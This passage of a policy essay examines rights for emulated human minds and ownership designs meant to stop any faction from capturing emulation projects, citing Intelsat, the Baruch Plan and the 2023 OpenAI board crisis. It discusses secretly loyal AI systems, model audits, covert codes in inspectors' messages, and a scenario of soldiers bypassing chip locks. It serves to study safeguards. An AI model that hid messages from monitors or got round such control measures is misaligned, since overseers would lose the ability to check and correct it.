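Protection from deletion would cost an operator little, because the disks for Ana's saved state cost about $35,000. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that even if some AI systems became legal persons, American law would allow the authorities to suspend a dangerous one, as long as they saved its state and reviewed the decision. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. The same reasoning would let an operator suspend Ana on safety grounds, so someone independent of the operator would have to review the decision.

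The right would be more useful if it also covered resets. The operator would then have to save each copy who refused an order before trying again. For 300 attempts, storage would add as much as $10.5 million to a bill of about $2 million, although storing only the changes would cost less. More importantly, a court could restart any of the 300 saved copies and ask what had happened.

A right to computing time would threaten the operator's power most directly. If Ana owned the hardware she runs on, the operator could no longer end her life by ending her employment. At $50,000 for each chip and its share of a data centre, the hardware for one copy would cost $1 billion. No operator would volunteer to pay that much, and few governments would pay it for many people.

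Consent needs limits as well. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that one unusually compliant person could agree to copying until the copies formed "an enormous exploited underclass". They suggest that an earlier saved version of a mind could observe the effects of a change to that mind and then approve or veto it. This would protect Ana from an edit that made her like being edited, as long as the operator hadn't chosen the earlier version for its docility.

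Some of the rights also conflict with the precautions against insiders. Dvorsky wanted emulated people to have full access to their own source code, which is very close to the access Viktor would need to take over a project.

### Manufactured voters and claimants

Equal rights that included the vote could make an operator more powerful. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that under democratic principles digital minds would gain political control once they formed a large majority, and that elections might then depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones".

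Suppose every copy had a vote and took ten minutes to cast it. An owner with 4 million chips could run 200 full copies at a time, or 14,400 over a twelve-hour polling day, at nearly $7,000 a vote. Those votes might decide a close local election. If the owner instead ran imitations that each needed only one chip, they could cast 288 million votes at 33 cents each, far more than Americans have ever cast in a presidential election.

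Giving copies only part of a vote would not solve the problem. Schwitzgebel argues in *Debatable AI Persons* that large numbers of beings with partial rights could still sway elections. If each copy had a hundredth of a vote, the owner could produce 2.9 million votes in a day.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves should share their voting power with the copies. Five hundred copies of one person would have one vote between them, and making more copies would not add votes. But copies who had lived apart for twenty years, with different jobs and politics, would each still have only a five-hundredth of a vote. The rule would also need to change for companies that run copies, because a company has no vote to share.

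The law could also make new copies wait before they can vote. Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, considers a seven-year wait, similar to the one many immigrants face before they can apply for citizenship, but thinks it could still cause political chaos after a few elections. If the wait were measured in calendar time, an operator could store a million copies and wake them on polling day. If the law also required seven years of running time, each vote would cost $2.5 billion for a full copy and about $123,000 for an imitation. Schwitzgebel also considers letting each person copy themselves only once a year, but the population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade.

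At present costs, copies' claims to public money would be a bigger problem for governments than their votes. If a state guaranteed running time to every copy, an operator that owned the computers could start a thousand copies of Ana and collect $350 billion a year from the government.

Shulman and Bostrom propose that anyone who creates a mind could be required to post a bond large enough to meet its needs. A bond covering forty years of computing time would be $14 billion for a full copy and $700,000 for a one-chip imitation. This looks like the best answer to manufactured claimants, because whoever decides to make a copy has to pay for her. However, only the richest operators could then create anyone. The alternative they mention, a quota of permits, would give similar power to whoever issued them.

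Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They would allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies had the same moral status as anyone else.

Separating protection from political power would be safer. A ban on torturing or deleting copies gives an operator no extra influence, however many copies it makes, so a state could introduce the ban before the first human emulation. Votes could come later, with a cap on each template's copies. Until then, copies would depend on voters who might not care much about them. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. Shulman and Bostrom also compare giving humans a permanent privilege with past doctrines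 of racial supremacy. They accept that some digital minds may differ enough from people to justify different treatment, but they don't apply this reasoning to whole brain emulations.

### Proving that an operator broke the law

Suppose Ana has all the rights in the table, and the operator resets her 200 times until she agrees to black out a district. To sue, she would need to know what had happened, reach a lawyer and produce evidence. But the resets erased her memory of the earlier attempts, and the operator relays her messages and keeps the logs. If a judge asked to question her, the operator could start a copy from a state saved before the first order, and that copy would honestly testify that nobody had mistreated her.

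Illegal copying might leave even less evidence. The owner of a stolen car notices the theft, but Ana would feel nothing if someone started another copy of her in a different building.

Courts can partly make up for missing records. American federal judges can tell a jury to assume that electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that deliberately destroyed it. Legislators could go further and require courts to presume a breach whenever an operator can't account for its computing time. But someone still has to bring the case, and nobody will sue over a copy whose existence is secret. Girardi could sue Emotiv because he had bought the headset and knew that the company held his data. Even after he won, an outsider would have found it hard to check that no backup survived.

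Bostrom and Shulman think society may need an equivalent of child protection services for digital minds, with authority to monitor privately owned computers. Chomanski is doubtful, citing studies that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. The same objection applies to Sandberg's proposals, because ordinary people with their own interests would have to enforce them. Mistreatment of digital minds may also be harder to detect than child abuse, which a teacher may notice from a child's bruises.

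Chomanski would rather let emulated people choose who protects them. Copies who earned money could hire one of several competing security agencies, or they could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their taxes. This might work with many operators, but if there were only one, Ana could not move to another, and she could hardly hire an agency if the operator controlled her bank account and messages.

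Two of Chomanski's other ideas would help more. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of the damages. If the law extended this to human copies, a technician who found 200 refusals in the logs would have a financial reason to report them, although some people might also profit from letting abuse continue. He also suggests that people sign contracts with protection agencies before they are scanned. Ana could then refuse the scan until the operator gave the agency access to the machines and to records that the operator could not alter alone.

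## Ownership and governance designs against capture

An agency that protects Ana by inspecting the operator's machines is useful only if the operator can't buy it, threaten it or have it abolished. The same is true of any board, court or treaty meant to restrain whoever runs emulations. A simple test for all of them is whether one faction could gain control of the scans, the software and the computers together. The project's founders and the government of the country where the machines are located need the closest attention because they start with the most access, but the faction could also be a criminal group or a foreign power.

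### Separate owners

Under this design, one company scans brains, another owns the emulation software, and others own the computers. The law forbids them from buying one another and requires each to serve every lawful customer on equal terms. A regulator decides which customers are lawful.

American telephone regulators tried something similar. On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local networks to seven regional companies, which had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms. One of the seven, later called SBC, bought two of the others in the 1990s. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name, and the following year it bought a fourth regional company. By then customers could switch to mobile and cable companies, so the mergers did less harm than they would have in 1984. Brain emulation might have no such substitutes, and a series of mergers that each looked harmless could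 put its infrastructure back under one owner.

Separate ownership also protects people whose scans are in storage much better than people who are running, who need the protection most. To run Ana, a computing company has to load her scan and the neuron model into its own machines, and from then on it holds all three inputs.

The duty to serve everyone has a drawback too. It stops a software company from refusing an opposition party, but it requires the company to supply an elected president who wants 200 copies of a police planner. If suppliers could refuse customers they thought dangerous, they would be choosing who governs.

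### Joint custody

Several independent bodies could each hold part of a cryptographic key, and the computers could be built so that they won't start, copy or alter an emulation until enough of those bodies agree. The operator would manage the machines day to day, but the key-holders would decide which emulations run on them.

The internet's address system has worked roughly like this since 2010. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, keeps the system's master key at two guarded sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world who hold keys to deposit boxes there, and at least three must normally take part before staff can use the master key. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a session for using the key by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. Nobody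 abused this arrangement, but it weakened the volunteers' check on ICANN.

The number of keys required matters a great deal. Suppose each key-holder has a 10% chance of falling under a faction's control and, separately, a 10% chance of being unreachable when an honest operator needs approval:

| Keys required | Chance that the faction gets enough keys | Chance that an honest request fails |
|---|---|---|
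| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key-holders to sign looks best, but only if the key-holders are independent. If there is a 5% chance that one government can force three of them to sign, the risk of capture is at least 5%. No government should therefore have power over more than two of the five, whether through appointments, budgets or the police.

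Joint custody would make it much harder to wear down Ana's refusals. An operator who wanted to reset her 300 times would have to ask the key-holders for permission each time, and they would wonder why. But an operator with 200 copies that it replaces every hour would make 4,800 requests a day. The key-holders would soon automate their approval, and an operator could then hide 300 suspicious resets among thousands of ordinary ones. It would be better for the key-holders to approve a fixed number of resets for each job and examine any request for more.

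The most likely failure is that the key-holders agree to suspend the rules during an emergency, real or invented. A government that has the chips and good engineers might also eventually bypass the locks and run the chips without the keys.

### An international consortium

In 1946 the United States proposed to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under international ownership. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended a world authority that would control uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Nations could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. The panel thought inspection alone would fail as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves, because inspectors could not police the rivalry between them.

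The panel accepted that the authority could not defend a plant against its host country. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones within their borders. A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning, and the panel thought the seizing country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war.

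An emulation authority couldn't rely on a delay between the capture of a site and its use, since soldiers who captured a working data centre could have the staff start another copy of an emulation in well under a minute. Giving every member country a complete site would also give every government the full set of scans, software and computers. The authority would instead have to split these between countries, with the stored scans in one and the computers in another.

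The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) added punishments for seizing the authority's plants, among other offences, and would have barred any country from vetoing them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side seemed inclined to change its position over the next six months.

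The UN's atomic energy commission adopted its report backing the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) records Gromyko's complaint that the proposals on the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

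*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international authority over atomic energy, but the order of the steps would have made the plan hard for any rival to accept. The United States would have kept its atomic plants while the authority established itself, and the report reassured Americans that they would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down partway through. A country that had already emulated a human would want the same reassurance, so governments would find it easier to agree on joint ownership before any of them had something to give up.

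Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, shows that a leading country will sometimes share control. The United States could have built the system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States chose partners largely to win influence in the Cold War, and that it needed other countries' consent for ground stations anyway. An emulation project would depend on other countries for chips instead, and the Netherlands and Taiwan could use their place in the supply chain to demand a vote.

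The founding treaty of 1964, published in Britain as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The members renegotiated these terms in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which took effect in 1973:

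| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61% at first, with a floor of about 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points from others | As for ordinary decisions |
| Manager of the satellites | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |

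The United States' share could not fall below 50.6%, because members who joined later could take no more than 17% of the votes, leaving it at least 83% of its original 61%. It could always block a major decision, but it needed another 12.5 points to make one. Britain (8.4%) and France (6.1%) could together supply those points, while Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points for some decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, so those three countries could then help the United States outvote all of Europe. Under the 1973 rules, the United States needed the support of three other governors even to block a decision.

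These rules worked well for satellites. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly for more than a decade, and the leading country gave up its majority without resisting. But voting rules only work if members accept losing a vote. Comsat managed the satellites until the transition, and its government could have ordered it to ignore the committee. Similarly, a 40% cap on votes would not stop a country from sending soldiers into an emulation data centre that it hosts.

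CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member country one vote in its council regardless of how much it pays. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 under a convention that bars military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. No single country has controlled it in seventy years, but that is weak evidence that the same design would work for emulation, because controlling a particle collider wouldn't help anyone rule a country. The publication rule also can't extend to human scans. CERN's design suits the research, such as the neuron model and the methods for preparing tissue, better than it suits custody of the people scanned.

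Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. It proposes a monopoly on developing such AI, with limits that would make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. It might not join for less, but an emulation consortium with that split would fail the capture test wherever a simple majority could decide which emulations are run.

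### A company bound by a nonprofit or trust

A company could keep ordinary investors but give a nonprofit or a group of trustees the power to choose its directors. The directors would hire and dismiss the chief executive, who would run the scanners and computers.

In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied most of OpenAI's computing, but it had no seat on the board. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, and nobody could overrule them.

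Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned. The board's formal powers had not changed since the 17th, but it faced losing nearly all of the company's staff. Late on 21 November the company announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

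Many of the employees had a financial stake in the outcome, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. They also used their power against the body that was supposed to restrain the chief executive. So a walkout doesn't always help the public, but it does mean that anyone who wants to run the company needs the consent of its employees.

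Copied staff would remove the need to keep employees' support. If 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had been copies on the company's own machines when the board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, only 70 people could have left for Microsoft. Whoever held the administrator passwords would have won the dispute, and could have chosen whether to consider the copies' opinions. A chief executive with the passwords could have ignored the dismissal and kept the company working, while a board with the passwords could have paused any copy that objected.

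In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring of 28 October 2025 gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, but almost the same people sat on both boards at first, which made it less likely that one board would overrule the other.

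Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees own no shares in the company, and over time they gain the right to choose more directors, up to a majority of the board. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Both structures separate control from profit, which helps the company resist investors who want it to cut corners. They do much less against a founder who already has all three inputs in one building. Trustees who suspect a secret copy can dismiss the chief executive, but they need an insider to tell them about the copy and someone with system access to enforce the dismissal. These structures most likely fail when the trustees are right and use their powers, but the chief executive keeps the loyalty of the staff or control of the money or machines.

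### Several competing projects

If several projects can each make and run emulations, no one has to design a perfect board. Each project decides for itself whom to scan and run, customers can leave a bad operator, and governments can use one project as leverage against another. Linssen and Koene also expect competition between operators to lower the cost of an accurate emulation. Lower costs would help the public afford one, but would also let each operator run more copies.

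Intelsat's later history supports the economic part of this argument. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It had to cut its prices, and its members privatised it in 2001. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging precedent. Once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, neither side could dominate the other, but the American stockpile grew to more than 31,000 warheads by 1967.

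Competition between countries also doesn't protect the people inside them. If the United States, China and the European Union each had one project, perhaps none would dominate the world, but the owner of each could still take over at home. Citizens are safer if at least two independent operators serve their country and don't depend on the same supplier. Five companies that all rent one neuron model would share any hidden function its owner had put in.

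### Audits, shared access and inspectors who forget

In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends measures that could strengthen any of these designs. Three of those measures also apply fairly well to emulation.

One design is to share access. Forethought wants several independent groups to have the most powerful AI capabilities, including auditors, legislators from all major parties and, in some cases, allied governments, so that no small group has them alone. If a president's office can rent copies of a constitutional lawyer, then the opposition, the courts and the electoral commission should be able to rent them too. At $40,000 an hour, they would need a public budget.

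Audits are another safeguard. Forethought would give independent auditors access to an AI model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. It also suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, so that anyone can later check whether the model has been altered. Fingerprinting would work well for a stored scan or a release of the emulation software, but badly for a running emulation, because the emulated person's synapses change whenever she learns something. Auditors would need a fingerprint of every saved state and a record of what happened between saves.

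Forethought also advises armed forces to buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that one supplier's secretly loyal systems can't carry out a coup by themselves. It adds that this safeguard fails if all the suppliers used the same AI project to design their products. For emulated officials, the same safeguard would require different templates and operators as well as different contracts.

Auditing a foreign rival is harder, because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating also see military secrets. Shulman proposes using emulations as the inspectors. Each rival power would contribute copies to a joint team, which would run inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. The members would all check what the team saw and heard, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages to the outside would be short and public, to prevent hidden codes. Regular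 resets would make the inspectors forget everything else they had learned.

The short messages would limit how much a spy could leak. If a team sent one yes-or-no report a day, a spy on the team could pass on at most 365 bits a year, or about 45 letters of text, and would have to raise false alarms to do it. Human inspectors can't be limited this tightly, because they remember what they saw when they go home.

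But the inspectors would have the same problem as Ana, because somebody owns the machines they run on. A host that controlled the resets could show the team a staged tour, reset the team if anyone became suspicious, and try a better tour until the report was favourable. The program could require every power's consent for each reset, but the powers would first have to trust the chips it runs on. A team of two full copies would also cost about $700 million a year to run. For the first emulation projects, human inspectors seem better, even though they remember secrets.

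### One project or several

The disagreement about how many projects there should be is partly about inspection. Baruch argued in 1946 that having a single lawful operator makes cheating easy to recognise, because any dangerous atomic plant that belongs to someone else is illegal. Similarly, if inspectors found 20,000 chips running a human brain, they would know at once whether that copy was lawful if there were only one licensed emulation operator, but would have to work it out if there were ten.

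However, that only makes unlicensed projects easier to find. Forethought points out that a single AI project would be hard to audit, because outsiders would not know enough about its methods and could not trust its own audits. A government that relied on it for everything would also have no alternative. The sole licensed project is the one most worth capturing, and only its own staff could check it properly.

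Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of being captured by a faction. With five projects instead of one, the chance of at least one capture rises from 5% to 23%, and the average number of captures is five times as high. Five projects are still safer than one if each capture does less than a fifth as much harm as capturing a sole project would. That seems likely for the world as a whole, because the captor would face four rivals of similar strength, but it is less clear for the people who live under the captor.

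Racing could reverse this result. If competition made every project skip precautions and tripled its chance of capture to 15%, five projects would be safer than one only if each capture did less than a fifteenth as much harm. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid AI development is already leading companies to cut corners. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead, because it makes miscalculation more likely.

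Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers the same choice for AI and finds it very unclear which option is better. Merging Western projects would end the race between them, but China might speed up in response. A single project could spend more on security but might provoke more serious attacks. The paper tentatively concludes that merging would be a mistake because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise argues that several projects could remove much of the danger.

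Scanning and computing for emulation don't need the same ownership design. A scanning plant can't run emulations without computers, and sharing one plant would remove one reason to race and, on the higher estimates, save tens of billions of dollars. Having several independent owners matters most for computing, because a faction could use it to turn stored brain scans into a workforce.

### A combined arrangement under attack

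In one possible design, twelve countries build a scanning plant together, and none may hold more than 25% of the votes. The plant encrypts each scan as it comes off the microscopes and sends the file to a vault in a second country. Five bodies in five countries hold the keys, and any three can authorise a copy. A trust in a third country licenses the neuron model to every approved operator, and outside auditors keep fingerprints of each release. Four companies in four countries run the copies. Each copy's permit expires after 24 hours unless the key-holders renew it, and no ministry may take more than a third of its emulated staff from one company.

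The president of the country that hosts the plant decides to stay in office after losing an election. One of the four companies also operates there. The company has 4 million chips, most of them used for ordinary AI work, and is running 50 copies made from ten templates. The templates include Ana and a police planner.

1. The president orders the company to start 150 more copies of the police planner. The company asks the key-holders. The one in the president's own country agrees, and the other four want to know why a country at peace needs so many. The request fails, and four foreign institutions now know about it.
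2. Soldiers occupy the scanning plant. They get the microscopes and some half-finished tissue, but no readable scans. Scanning a new template would take about a year, and many of the technicians have gone home.
3. Soldiers move on to the data centre. The 50 copies are running there, so their brains and the neuron model are in the chips' memory, ready to use. The president is one step away from holding all three inputs.
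4. The company's rules tell the night shift to cut the power if armed men enter. That would clear the memory, and the copies would lose only the hours since their last encrypted backup in the vault abroad. But the rule depends on a few technicians obeying it with guns pointed at them.
5. If they hesitate, the president has until the permits expire to get round the locks on the chips. Suppose the engineers succeed. They can save the 50 copies on about 6,000 disks, clear the AI work off the other chips, and run 200 copies.

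The arrangement has then failed the capture test inside one country. The 200 copied officials would remain in the ministries even though the president has no access to the other templates, and even if the three foreign companies supplied the opposition and chip makers stopped deliveries. The weak point is the running copy, as it was under separate ownership, and requiring more votes or keys would not fix it.

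Splitting each running copy between two countries might guard against capture. Signals take several milliseconds to pass between the two halves of a living brain, and light travels about 200 kilometres along a fibre in one millisecond. Two data centres a few hundred kilometres apart, on opposite sides of a border, could therefore each run half of Ana's brain at normal speed. Soldiers who seized one centre would have only half of her, and the other country could stop her by cutting the cable. Nobody has tried this with any brain model. It would also be less secure than it sounds, because people who lose half of their brain to surgery can keep many of their abilities, so the captured half might still be able to do some police planning for the president.
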